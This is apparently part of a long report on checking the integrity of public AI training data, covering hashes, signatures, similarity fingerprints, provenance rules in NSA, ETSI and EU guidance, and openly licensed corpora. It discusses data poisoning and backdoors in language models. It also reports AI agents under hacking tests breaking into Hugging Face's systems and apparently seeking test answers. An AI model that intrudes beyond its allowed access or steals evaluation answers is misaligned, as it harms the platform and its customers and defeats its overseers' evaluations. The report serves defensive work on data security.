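An MD5 hash has 128 bits, so making a file that matches a particular hash by trial and error would take about 2^128 attempts. Finding any two files with the same hash would take only about 2^64, because each new file could match any of the earlier ones. Researchers have found shortcuts that let an ordinary computer find such a pair. A 2007 paper that Lohn cites showed how to create one starting from two files with different contents.

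An attacker could use this against a trusted repository by preparing a sound dataset and a poisoned one, then adding a specially calculated block of data to each so that both had the same MD5 hash. They would submit the sound file, and the repository's reviewers would inspect it, approve it and publish its hash. The attacker could later send people the poisoned file, and its hash would match the published one.

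The attack works only for someone who helped prepare both files. Nobody has published a practical way to make a poisoned file that matches the MD5 hash of a dataset somebody else made honestly, so OpenML's MD5 hash for Iris is still useful. But when a stranger prepared the dataset, a match proves little, because the stranger may have a second file with the same hash. SHA-256 removes the problem with almost no extra effort. Finding two matching files by trial and error would take about 2^128 attempts, and there is no known practical shortcut.

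### What libraries check in 2026

MD5 is still in use. In a March 2026 copy of the code for Torchvision, the image library that accompanies the neural network tool PyTorch, a comment reads "we perform a MD5 check everywhere". The copy is on the package-hosting site Gemfury. The developers say there that the check is not for cryptography. They use it to catch damaged downloads, which MD5 does well. The expected hash is an optional input, so the function can run without one.

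PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.datasets.mnist* imports the same function for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In 2021 Lohn singled out MNIST's home site for sending files without encryption, which would let someone on the network alter them in transit. Even an MD5 check helps against this, because the attacker would have to produce an altered file with the same hash as an original they did not create.

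Scikit-learn offers a stronger check in *fetch_file*, a download function added in version 1.6. The function checks a file's SHA-256 hash only if the user supplies the expected value.

Hugging Face's loading function, load_dataset, has several levels of checking. MindNLP, a library with a version of the same function, documents "BASIC_CHECKS" as the default. Unless the user names a revision, load_dataset loads the dataset's "main" version, which its maker can change at any time. Two people who run the same code a month apart may therefore get different data, with no error message.

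### Hashes of files and records

A hash of a whole file shows whether two copies are identical, but not what differs between them. Hashing each record separately shows which records differ. With Iris, for example, someone could hash each of the 150 flowers in Fisher's table and compare the results with hashes of the rows in UCI's file. If both files wrote the numbers in the same format, only rows 35 and 38 would fail to match, and the user could check those two flowers instead of rereading the whole table. The image hashes that Carlini and colleagues recommended for lists of web links work the same way.

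Record hashes can also be used to check records in a partial copy. If someone makes a derivative dataset by taking half the records unchanged, each of those records still matches its original hash, though the whole file does not. Checking only the records present would miss deletions and repeats, so the maker should also publish a hash of the complete list.

A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes long, so storing one for each of the 5.53 billion entries in LAION's cleaned list would take about 177 gigabytes. That is small compared with several hundred terabytes of images, but awkward to attach to every model as a record of its training data.

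### Signatures

A hash is only as trustworthy as the place where the user found it. If a dataset and its hash are on the same web page, an intruder who can replace one can probably replace the other.

A digital signature addresses this problem. The dataset's maker creates a pair of linked keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. They use the secret key to compute a signature from the file's hash. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that file. An intruder who replaces the file on the website cannot produce a valid signature for the new one. Users need the maker's real public key, because otherwise an attacker could offer a poisoned file signed with their own key.

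Signatures would have helped in only one of Lohn's two software cases. If SSH Decorator's author had signed each release with a key stored elsewhere, the attacker could not have passed off the altered code as genuine with the stolen password alone. But a signature would not have protected Event-Stream's users, because the person who altered the code was by then its legitimate maintainer and could have signed it.

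A signature therefore shows who vouched for a file, but it doesn't prove that the contents are true or that no one had tampered with them before signing. Lohn imagines a data collector for a foreign intelligence agency who relabels a picture of a fighter jet as a passenger jet. If the collector did this before the dataset was released, the dataset's maker would unknowingly sign the false label along with the rest of the data.

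Honest mistakes can also pass a signature check. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* describes a UCI dataset of a German bank's customers, which researchers use to test predictions of credit risk. Its documentation mixed up or misdescribed the categories of eight variables, including whether a customer rented or owned a home. The researcher Groemping worked out the correct meanings from early papers about the data and donated a corrected dataset in 2019, but the 1994 original has still been widely used. If UCI had signed the original, the signature would still be valid despite these errors.

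Software makers routinely use signatures. Hugging Face, for example, signs the container images (programs packaged with everything they need to run) on a service it provides with Dell, and publishes a hash for each. Signatures are less common for ordinary dataset downloads. Scikit-learn's *fetch_file*, for instance, accepts a hash but not a signature.

Many dataset makers would also have little provenance to vouch for. Kapitsaki (2026), in *Regulatory compliance-readiness in the AI Supply Chain*, examined 11,682 Hugging Face datasets with a description page and at least 500 downloads. Very few came with explicit information about how they were made and where the data came from. A signature on one of the others would identify the uploader but not the sources of the data.

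### Similarity fingerprints

Hashes and signatures test whether two datasets are identical. A developer may instead want to know how much of one dataset is in another, for instance after learning that a dataset they once used was poisoned. A similarity fingerprint lets them estimate this overlap without either party sharing its data.

In May 2025, the security company Trail of Bits released *Datasig*, a prototype tool for making dataset fingerprints. It measures the overlap between two datasets with the Jaccard index, J, which is the number of records they share divided by the number of distinct records in the two combined.

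Datasig hashes every record, then applies MinHash, which in effect shuffles the hashes into many random orders and keeps only the first hash in each. Trail of Bits used 400 orders, so the fingerprint is 400 numbers long whether the dataset has a thousand records or a billion. Two people can compare fingerprints by counting the positions where the numbers match.

Suppose dataset A has records P, Q, R and S, and dataset B has Q, R, S and T. They share three records out of five, so J is 3/5, or 60%. The table shows each record's place in five shuffles.

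| Shuffle | P | Q | R | S | T | First in A | First in B | Agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | Q | Q | Yes |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 | P | R | No |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 2 | S | S | Yes |
| 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 1 | P | T | No |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | R | R | Yes |

The fingerprints agree in three of five positions, which gives an estimate of 60%. The method works because each of the five records is equally likely to come first overall. The fingerprints agree in a given position if that record is Q, R or S, because it then comes first in both datasets, and differ if it is P or T, which only one dataset contains. The chance of agreement is therefore 3/5, the same as J.

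The example's estimate is exactly right because each record comes first in one of its shuffles. With five random shuffles, an estimate of 40% or 80% would be unsurprising. The typical error is √(J(1 − J)/k), where J is the true overlap and k is the number of shuffles. For two datasets with an overlap of 50%, it is about 22 percentage points with five shuffles and 2.5 with 400. Trail of Bits gives a margin of about 5% for its 400-number fingerprints. That is twice the typical error at 50% overlap, so roughly one estimate in 20 would be off by more than the margin.

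The company tested Datasig on MNIST. The full training set and half of it have a true overlap of 50%, and Datasig estimated 52.5%, from 210 agreements out of 400. When the researchers compared the merged training and test sets with the test set alone, the true overlap was 14.28% and the estimate was 13%. For the separate training and test sets, which have no images in common, the estimate was 0%.

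High agreement between fingerprints is good evidence that two datasets consist mostly of the same records, but poor evidence that neither contains poison. If someone copies a clean dataset of 100 million documents and adds 250 poisoned ones, the number that was enough in Souly and colleagues' experiment, the expected number of differences among the 400 numbers in each fingerprint is 0.001. The fingerprints would therefore almost certainly be identical. Comparing SHA-256 hashes of the two files would reveal the change.

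Trail of Bits also suggests using fingerprints to detect that a model may have been trained on compromised data. This should work if the compromised dataset made up much of the training data, but it is unreliable if the dataset was a small part. If a developer mixed 5,000 bad records into a million, the bad dataset and the whole would overlap by only 0.5%. Their fingerprints would match in two positions on average, with about a 13% chance of matching in none. A full list of record hashes would take up more space but would find all 5,000.

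Like record hashes, the fingerprints count only identical records as shared. Cropping every picture, or changing one pixel in each, would reduce the measured overlap to zero. The prototype also uses SHA-1, an older hash with the same kind of weakness as MD5, though Trail of Bits is testing alternatives. The developer chooses which files to fingerprint, so the fingerprint can't prove that they trained a particular model on those files.

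### Permanent identifiers and versions

To use a published hash or fingerprint, people need to know which release of a dataset it describes. A DOI, the permanent identifier that journals give papers, can help because it still leads to the right page if the page moves. According to *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking*, both Kaggle and Hugging Face issue DOIs for datasets, but many machine-learning datasets still lacked one in 2024 and were available only on GitHub or a researcher's own site. The paper recommends that repositories assign a new version number and explain what changed whenever a data file changes, which would have spared users of Iris much of their confusion. Users still need a hash to check the file, because a DOI only locates the dataset.

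A dataset's name is a less reliable identifier. A copy of scikit-learn's manual hosted by TU Dortmund warns that several OpenML datasets can share a name but have entirely different contents. A request by name returns the earliest version that is still active. If OpenML deactivates that version because of a serious fault, the same request later returns different data. Requesting the dataset by its ID number avoids this.

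Unit 42, a security research group, also points out that when the author of a Hugging Face model deletes their account, someone else can take the account name and publish a different model at the old address. Hugging Face dataset addresses contain account names too, so datasets may be open to the same substitution. A user who had saved a SHA-256 hash of the original dataset could detect the change by comparing it with the hash of the new download.

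### Dependence on one host

Lohn wanted trusted parties to control the sites that distribute data, and worried about Chinese alternatives to GitHub. But the more people rely on one trusted site, the more an intruder could gain by breaking into it.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's internal systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported no evidence of tampering with public datasets or models. The company had verified that its published software was clean but was still working out whether the agents had reached customers' data.

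Hugging Face published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on July 27. According to its summary, which is reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the agents accessed five customer datasets and no others were affected. The datasets' names and files suggested a connection with the test the agents were taking, and Hugging Face believes the agents were trying to steal the answers. To establish what had happened, its investigators recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions from the agents' own logs and compared them with the platform's records.

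Hugging Face checked its software more directly. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the published packages and container images matched their expected hashes. The agents had gained permission to change some of the company's source code, but a review found no unauthorised changes.

The hosted datasets are therefore probably intact. The logs were detailed, and agents looking for answers had no obvious reason to alter anyone's training data. But the hash comparison that noze describes covered software, while the finding about datasets rests mainly on logs, which may be incomplete. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* similarly notes that the company saw no bulk copying in the logs it reviewed, but that this does not prove no data was taken.

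The evidence also comes mostly from Hugging Face itself. Outside forensic specialists helped the company, but noze noted that no independent forensic confirmation had appeared. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) followed in late August, but it covered the agents' conduct rather than the state of the hosted data.

Anyone who had saved a dataset's SHA-256 hash before the break-in could download the file again and check whether it had changed, without relying on the company's logs. Most people had probably not saved one. Lohn's proposed list of hashes would let everyone do the same check for the datasets on it, if an organisation other than the host kept the list.

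## What government guidance and standards ask of public data

Lohn's list would make a government responsible for identifying sound copies. The official guidance and standards published since 2025 leave most of that work to the people who make and use the datasets.

The fullest advice on public data is in the May 2025 guidance from the NSA and its partners, *AI Data Security*. It is mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily operations, including American defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. *AI Data Security* gives different advice for three kinds of large web dataset: "curated" lists of links such as LAION-2B, "collected" snapshots of editable sites such as Wikipedia, and "web-crawled" pages.

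### Curated, collected and crawled data

The agencies ask the most of people who make curated lists. Besides publishing a hash of every item, the maker should periodically download the items again, inspect any that have changed, and remove or flag them. In Conceptual Captions 3M, one of the smaller lists that Carlini and colleagues studied, about 1.8 million images had changed by 2023, and inspecting each for ten seconds would take 5,000 hours. Removing every changed image without inspecting it would be quicker, but the list would shrink at each check, and its maker would have to number the versions so users knew which one they had.

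The agencies say that users of collected data should check it for manipulation and use only snapshots that "a trusted party" has verified. They do not name anyone who does this for Wikipedia. Like Carlini and colleagues, they also suggest randomising or delaying snapshots, but they accept that these defences rely on reviewers who can spot malicious edits. A reviewer might miss a hidden watermark, for example, because the edit would look valid to a person but still affect a machine.

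The agencies make each organisation that uses crawled data responsible for ensuring, through its own checks, that the data contains no malicious or inaccurate material. For organisations without the resources to do this, crawled data is "not recommended until some sort of trust infrastructure can be implemented". The agencies do not explain what this infrastructure would be.

A reasonable reading of this advice is that an organisation should avoid crawled data if it lacks the resources to screen it seriously. A literal reading would rule out crawled data for everyone, because no organisation can ensure that billions of pages contain nothing inaccurate. The agencies evidently don't mean that, since they tell builders of foundation models (large models that others adapt) to make every effort to filter out bad data, but call filtering "a best-effort endeavor" and consider it impractical for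 now to prescribe exact methods. They also don't specify how much screening is enough, so two careful organisations could reach opposite decisions about the same crawl.

An organisation that avoids crawled data may still be exposed to it through a model that another company trained on such data. The agencies address this mainly through certification.

### Can anyone certify that data is clean?

The agencies describe two certificates. The much easier one to give comes from the provider of a dataset or model, who attests that it is "free from known compromised data". Users should strongly consider requiring this certificate before they use a third party's dataset or model.

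Almost any honest provider could sign that certificate, because it covers only what the provider knows. LAION could have signed one for LAION-5B before Stanford disclosed the links to abuse material in December 2023, and so could a provider who has never looked for poisoned data. The agencies do not name any register of compromised data for providers to consult, so the certificate's value depends on how hard the provider searched.

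A more useful certificate would give the hash of the exact release, the date, and the checks the provider ran. For example, it might record that on a certain day the provider compared every image with two named lists of known bad images and found no matches. A buyer could then see what the search covered and ask the provider to repeat it when a new list came out.

Makers of curated lists should certify, to the best of their ability, that the dataset contained no malicious or inaccurate material when they published it. This is the harder certificate to give, and UCI could not honestly give it for Iris, because its own description of the dataset identifies three wrong values.

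For a large dataset, even a big sample would be weak support for such a claim. If 250 of 100 million documents were poisoned, a random sample would need about 1.2 million documents to have a 95% chance of including at least one poisoned document. At a minute per document, reading the sample would take one person 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work, and that person would have to recognise the poison on sight. The words "to the best of their ability" make it possible to sign the certificate, but they also make it a statement about the signer's effort.

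The agencies would also like providers to describe their filters and supply evidence that the filters work, such as test results. This evidence is more informative than a certificate. A provider could plant harmless test documents among its raw data, as Graf and colleagues did with comments, and report how many got through. But a good result would show only that the filters catch poison resembling the test documents.

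### Advice that later experiments call into question

Among other measures, the agencies suggest adding clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned examples and the model "forgets" them. Later experiments suggest that this is a poor defence against backdoors. More clean data did not stop the attack by Souly and colleagues, and similar clean data strengthened the attack by Clarke and colleagues. The advice may still be sound for false claims without a trigger.

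The agencies also suggest monitoring a model's accuracy over time. They say a slow decline probably means the world has changed since training, while a sudden one probably means an attack. But a backdoor may not cause either, since Hu and colleagues' poisoned models scored normally on benchmarks.

Another suggestion is to train several different models and compare their answers, since poison may affect only some of them. This fails if all the models learned from the same public dataset. Dividing the dataset among the models would work better. If a developer split a crawl containing 250 poisoned documents at random among five models, each would get about 50, fewer than the 100 that failed in Souly and colleagues' experiment. But each model would have only a fifth of the data, and an attacker who expected the split could plant five times as many documents.

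Newer guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and agencies in seven other countries (2025) is more cautious about hashes. Like Sherman, the agencies warn that hashes miss changes made before publication. They advise organisations to prefer reputable providers, keep outside data on isolated systems, and scan it for poison and other malicious content before moving it to their own systems. As the filter tests showed, such a scan may miss poison.

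The Australian guidance also says that earlier joint reporting "confirmed that adversarial actors are already poisoning AI training data", but its case study names no attack or victim. The May 2025 guidance says in general terms that malicious actors use data poisoning, and its discussion of web datasets relies on research by Carlini and colleagues, who found no real attacks.

### ETSI's rules on records

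If nobody can guarantee that public data is clean, developers need a way to find out later whether they used a bad part of it. This is the European standards body ETSI's main concern about public data.

ETSI published *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* as a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025. In December it issued an updated version as a European Standard, EN 304 223. The standard builds on a British government code of practice, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. Both versions have 13 principles and the same provisions on public data. "Shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation.

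Under Principle 5, on protecting assets, developers must keep an inventory of their assets, control versions, and check and clean data as far as their access allows. They must also protect sensitive data, such as training or test data, from unauthorised access, but this requirement has little meaning for a file that anyone can download. ETSI recognises this in Principle 6, which exempts publicly available data from the requirement to confine training data to developers' training and development systems.

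ETSI refers readers of Principle 5 to Principle 7, on the supply chain, for details on securing data. Principle 7's provisions cover software, models and "components", but none mentions datasets. An organisation that uses a poorly documented component must be able to justify the choice in writing, assess the risk and share the explanation with its users. If a dataset counts as a component, this would apply to a company that built a product on the copy of Iris whose licence is "unknown (from Weka repository)".

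ETSI's May 2025 guide to the specification does include datasets in its supply-chain advice (ETSI, 2025). ETSI notes that a software bill of materials, the usual machine-readable list of a program's parts, does not cover models or datasets, and that equivalents for machine learning are still emerging. Until they mature, ETSI suggests using file checksums and tracking where datasets came from.

The clearest rule on public data is in ETSI's Principle 8. It requires developers to document how they obtained public training data, where it came from and how they used it in the model, because ETSI reasons that they will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. ETSI recommends, but does not require, that the record include at least the source, such as the address of a scraped page, and the date and time the developer obtained the data. These details make the record useful for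 tracing.

### Tracing poison from an address and a time

Suppose a website's owner discovers that an intruder replaced an article with poisoned text from March 3 to March 9. A developer whose records show a visit to that page on March 5 probably has the poisoned version, while one whose only visit was on March 20 probably does not. A developer who recorded only "web data, spring 2026" cannot tell which version it collected.

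The method is less reliable when a developer gets the page from someone else's crawl. If Common Crawl copied the page on March 5 and the developer downloaded that crawl in June, a record with only the June date would make the page wrongly appear safe. The developer also needs the time of the original copy. Zhang and colleagues used such times to match a page of tarpit output in Common Crawl with the same page in FineWeb.

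Even the right address and time show only that a crawler visited, not what it received. Poison Fountain, for example, generates a new response to every request. Storing the text, or a hash of it, would show whether the crawler received poisoned text if investigators had a copy of the poison for comparison. ETSI requires hashes for model components that a developer releases to others, but not for training data.

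Adding them would take little storage. If an average web address takes 100 bytes, a time 8 and a SHA-256 hash 32, the records for a billion pages would come to about 140 gigabytes. The NSA guidance goes further and recommends a signed database where people can add entries but cannot change earlier ones without being noticed. Whenever someone permanently crops or resizes an image, the new version should get its own entry, so that a developer could find the altered copies of a poisoned original.

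Developers who learn they are affected still have to repair the model. In one example in ETSI's guide, a small organisation releases an open model and accepts data from volunteers, requiring an address and a time with every contribution. If someone reports poisoning, the organisation stops accepting data, checks its datasets and returns to an earlier saved version of the model. Returning to an earlier version works if the poisoned data arrived late in training, but if it was scattered throughout, as in Souly and colleagues' experiment, only a very early version would be free of it.

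### Datasets that academics publish

ETSI did not design either version of the standard for academics who create and test AI systems only for research and will not deploy them. This exclusion is reasonable for the systems, since a classifier that a student trains on the Iris dataset does not need a disaster recovery plan.

It is less clear whether ETSI's exclusion for academics covers datasets. Academics made many of the widely shared ones, including DukeMTMC, and a dataset can end up in other people's products even if its maker never deploys anything. The exclusion depends on whether the academic's own system is deployed, and ETSI does not address researchers who publish only data.

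Such a researcher might instead count as a "data custodian", which ETSI defines as anyone who controls the permissions or the integrity of data used in an AI system. By that definition, UCI would be the custodian of its own Iris file but not of the copies on Hugging Face or GitHub. A company that stored a copy for training would be the custodian of that copy.

It would make little practical difference, because ETSI addresses Principle 8 mainly to developers. Custodians must track their data and control its versions, but no provision requires the maker of a public dataset to publish its hash or describe its origin. The company that builds a product therefore has to document data whose history perhaps only the maker knows. The company's record can be complete from the day of the download and still contain no evidence of earlier tampering.

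### What EU law requires in 2026

The EU's AI Act requires companies that place general-purpose AI models on the EU market, including open-source models, to publish a summary of their training data. They must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which has a section for "publicly available datasets". These are ready-made collections from third parties that anyone can download for free, including Common Crawl's snapshots.

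The company must name and link to each large public dataset. A dataset is large if, after filtering, it makes up more than 3% of the public data of the same type, such as text or images, that the company used for training. Smaller datasets need only a general description.

The threshold is unrelated to how much data poisoning requires. A company that trained on 10 trillion tokens of public text would not have to name a dataset of 299 billion tokens. That is about 700,000 times as much text as the 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' study.

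The company is also not asked for the version, hash or download date of each public dataset. It gives the month in which it last acquired training data, but only for the model as a whole. An entry reading "LAION-5B" would not show whether the company used the original list or the cleaned one, unless the link made this clear. For pages it crawls itself, the company gives the first and last month of collection and the domains that supplied the most content, but not individual addresses.

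These omissions make sense because the form is mainly meant to help copyright holders and others exercise their legal rights, and the Commission also wanted to protect trade secrets. But someone who learned that a dataset had been poisoned could use the summaries only to list companies to ask.

The rule took effect in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models already on the market when the rule took effect. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

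An amending law has postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Some will apply from December 2, 2027 and others from 2028, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. A draft European standard on the cybersecurity of these systems, CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*, covers data poisoning.

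In the United States, the standards agency NIST describes its main report on attacks against machine learning as voluntary guidance.

### Which parts are binding

The advice from the American and Australian agencies is not binding. The "shall" provisions in ETSI's standard, EN 304 223, bind only organisations that commit to it, for instance in a contract. National standards bodies had to adopt the standard by September 30, 2026, but this obligation does not apply to developers. Estonia's catalogue entry for the standard lists no EU directive or regulation as its basis.

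None of these documents approves public data for use without conditions. The table shows what each one asks for.

| Source | Public data covered | Answer | Who is bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | Lists of web links | Check: compare every item with its hash and discard mismatches | Nobody |
| NSA | Snapshots of editable sites | Check: use only snapshots that a trusted party has verified | Nobody |
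| NSA | Crawled web pages | Check, or avoid if resources are lacking | Nobody |
| Australian Cyber Security Centre | Any outside data | Check: isolate and test it before use | Nobody |
| ETSI | Public training data | Record: how it was obtained, its source and its use, preferably with address and time | Organisations that commit to the standard |
| European Commission | Public datasets used in general-purpose models | Record: publish names and links for large datasets and describe the rest | Companies placing these models on the EU market |

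## Models trained only on openly licensed data

The NSA advises organisations that can't vet web-crawled data to avoid it, but does not estimate what they would lose by doing so. Nobody seems to have trained a large language model only on data whose integrity they had verified. The closest measurements of that loss come from people who excluded most of the web for copyright reasons.

In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) gathered about eight terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text, then trained two language models on it, both called Comma.

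### What went into the Common Pile

The collection has 693 million documents from 30 sources. Code repositories supply 63% of the raw text by size and US patents another 13%. The rest includes research papers, court decisions, parliamentary debates, out-of-copyright books, Wikipedia and other wikis, question-and-answer sites, and transcripts of 1.1 million YouTube videos.

The team accepted a licence only if it let anyone use, change and share the text for any purpose. This was hard to check because of "license laundering", in which someone reposts a copyrighted work under an open licence they had no right to grant. The team dropped several sources because they doubted that the copyright holder had granted the licence. One was an existing set of YouTube transcripts, which they replaced by picking more than 2,000 YouTube channels by hand. For web pages, they searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots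 for Creative Commons licences, then examined the 1,000 domains with the most text. Only 537 passed, since a licence on a page may cover a single picture rather than the text. They also left out text written by AI models, because its legal status is unsettled.

Cleaning reduced the collection to 1.8 terabytes, or roughly 460 billion tokens. The team wanted a trillion, so they made six passes over many of the sources they considered best, but used only a quarter of the patents.

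### How Comma compares with ordinary models

Both Comma models have 7 billion parameters. One was trained on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion, in two passes through the same mixture. The table compares them with models of similar size trained on unlicensed text. MMLU consists of exam questions, HellaSwag tests whether a model can identify the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, PIQA tests physical common sense, and HumanEval tests programming, with ten attempts allowed per problem. The average covers these four tests and seven others.

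| Model | Training tokens | MMLU | HellaSwag | PIQA | HumanEval | Average of 11 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Comma v0.1-1T** | 1 trillion | 42.4 | 62.6 | 70.8 | 36.5 | 54.7 |
| Llama 7B | 1 trillion | 34.8 | 76.2 | 77.2 | 19.9 | 53.4 |
| StableLM 7B | 1 trillion | 45.2 | 75.6 | 77.0 | 23.1 | 54.0 |
| MPT 7B | 1 trillion | 30.2 | 77.6 | 77.3 | 27.3 | 54.3 |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | 1 trillion | 40.3 | 72.6 | 78.0 | 27.6 | 54.5 |
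| **Comma v0.1-2T** | 2 trillion | 49.8 | 64.4 | 72.5 | 44.2 | 57.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 trillion | 45.8 | 76.2 | 76.7 | 26.1 | 55.8 |
| DeepSeekLLM 7B | 2 trillion | 48.5 | 74.1 | 77.8 | 43.1 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | 77.0 | 77.0 | 78.2 | 94.5 | 71.3 |

Comma's smaller training run gave it a slightly higher average than the four models compared with it, but only because of the two programming tests. On the other nine tests, Comma averages 58.9 and the four models average between 59.7 and 59.9. On those nine tests, the 2-trillion-token Comma is about 1.5 points behind Llama 2 and DeepSeekLLM. Comma's worst result is on HellaSwag. Kandpal and colleagues point to research linking that test to personal blogs, tutorials, and pages about hobbies and sports, which are scarce in the Common Pile.

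The rivals date from 2023 and 2024, and developers have since become better at selecting web text, so the table probably makes Comma look better than it would against newer models. The team also ran a more even test, training identical models with 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens from each of several datasets. Across seven tests, the model trained on FineWeb, the filtered web crawl, averaged 42.4%, and the model trained on Comma's data averaged 39.2%. Most of the gap comes from three tests of common sense. On the two tests of academic knowledge, the model trained on Comma's data did as well as the FineWeb model or slightly better, although neither model's MMLU score was far above the 25% that guessing would give.

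A 3-point loss is modest, but training a leading general model takes far more text than these experiments used. Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, nearly 80 times as many as the cleaned Common Pile contains. Repeating the same text dozens of times would probably bring little benefit, and Kandpal and colleagues suspected that repetition had limited their 2-trillion-token model. Qwen3's higher scores don't measure the loss from using only open data, because Qwen3 had 18 to 36 times as much training and used different data. The supply of open text is growing, however, and about half of the Common Pile dates from 2020 or later.

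### Similar projects

Most similar projects have trained smaller models than Comma. *Common Corpus* (2025) describes two, with 350 million and 1.2 billion parameters, and reports that they perform about as well as models trained on unlicensed data.

In *MixtureVitae*, Nguyen, May and colleagues (2025) made a better-controlled comparison by training identical models with 1.7 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens from each of several datasets. Models trained on their own collection had a higher average score across ten general tests than those trained on Comma's data or Common Corpus, and scored slightly below those trained on the best web datasets. But MixtureVitae is a poor test of leaving out the web because it includes web pages, selected partly by searching for licence keywords, and a lot of text written by AI models. Those models have open licences, but they may have been trained on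 ordinary web pages, and their output could pass on hidden traits.

Other projects exclude less data. *Apertus* (2025) started from FineWeb and its multilingual successor and removed sites that block AI crawlers, which leaves most of the web available. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) measured the effect of respecting such blocks and found no significant loss in performance, though only for models small enough to train on an academic budget.

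On December 3, 2026, the OpenEuroLLM consortium released Prelude 9B, trained on about 10 trillion tokens, far more than Comma, and published the training data under an open licence (Faisal, 2026, *Europe's OpenEuroLLM Releases Prelude 9B, Its First Fully Open AI Model*). That licence does not establish that Prelude 9B, like Comma, was trained only on openly licensed documents. As Kandpal and colleagues point out about earlier web datasets, a licence on a collection does not necessarily cover the documents inside it.

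### An open licence is not a security check

A licence covers what people may do with a text, but not whether anyone has tampered with it. An attacker can put an open licence on a poisoned page as easily as anyone else. Pleias, the company that leads Common Corpus, did not exclude any openly licensed YouTube videos because of their contents, according to *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025). Tasnim, an Iranian news agency with ties to the Revolutionary Guards, is among the Common Pile's news sources because of its licence, though news makes up only 0.04% of Comma's training mixture.

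Licence rules can also exclude a source for reasons unrelated to security. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026), a mainly Dutch collection, excludes material under licences that require adaptations to carry the same terms. Wikipedia has such a licence, so this rule excludes it, although the Common Pile's rule allows it. Neither rule considers that strangers can edit Wikipedia.

Some of the licence checks improve security by accident. The Common Pile takes web text from only 537 approved domains, so someone who sets up a new website, as the Pravda network did many times, can't get its pages into the dataset. But strangers can write on many of the approved sources. The Wikipedia text includes the pages where editors discuss articles. The dataset also includes about 330,000 smaller wikis, many of which may have few people watching for vandalism. GitHub comments appear as first posted, without any later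 corrections.

The published list of sources can be used to estimate how much of Comma's training text a rule based on integrity would keep. The table groups the sources by who can add to them and counts repeated text each time the 1-trillion-token model trained on it.

| Who can add text | Main sources | Tokens (billions) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost anyone | Code repositories, question-and-answer sites, wikis, web pages, GitHub comments | 525 | 52% |
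| Researchers | Journal articles and preprints | 344 | 34% |
| Official bodies, or nobody now | Patents, court decisions, parliamentary and government records, old books | 106 | 11% |
| Publishers, teachers and others | Open-access books, textbooks, task datasets, news | 30 | 3% |

The grouping is rough, since some of the 537 web domains, for example, may publish only their own staff's work. A strict rule would keep only the official records and old books, about 11% of the mixture. That 11% includes 41 billion tokens of patents and patent applications, which applicants write themselves. Without them, the share falls to about 6%. A looser rule that also accepted research papers would keep 45%, but peer reviewers do not look for data poisoning, and preprints can appear without peer review.

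The 11% figure understates how much text would be available, because the team used most of the patents and government records sparingly. Counted once, the official records and old books come to 926 gigabytes, half of the cleaned collection. Patents make up 71% of those 926 gigabytes, so the shortage is mainly one of variety. The team ended Comma's training with a short phase on what they considered their best data, which included no official records or old books. About 59% of the data in that phase came from sources in the table's first row.

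KL3M, one of the datasets in Kandpal and colleagues' small-scale test, suggests roughly how much the strict rule would lower performance. It is an earlier collection with tighter licence rules than theirs, and consists almost entirely of government documents. The model trained on it averaged 34.2%, about 8 points below the one trained on FineWeb, while the model trained on Comma's data was about 3 points below. The comparison is inexact because KL3M lacks the old books that the strict rule would allow.

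### A model trained on old print

Old print is a natural candidate for a controlled dataset because nobody can alter every copy of a book printed in 1900. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) trained a model with 13 billion parameters, almost twice Comma's size, on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. They also trained a second model on FineWeb with the same design and amount of computing.

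The twin did better on average. Removing questions that made no sense from the viewpoint of 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models were similar at understanding language and handling numbers. Levine and colleagues suspect that poor scanning explains part of the remaining difference. In a separate experiment, training on machine-read text was only 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions of the same works, and simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Better scanning could reduce the performance lost by relying on old books. The team also estimates that it could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, several times the amount in the Common Pile's official records and old books.

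The team filtered its dataset of old books for anachronisms, but the model still learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Levine and colleagues say modern text can get in through wrongly dated files and later editors' introductions. An attacker could try the same routes, for instance by uploading a fake scan with an old date to an online library.

### Narrow models

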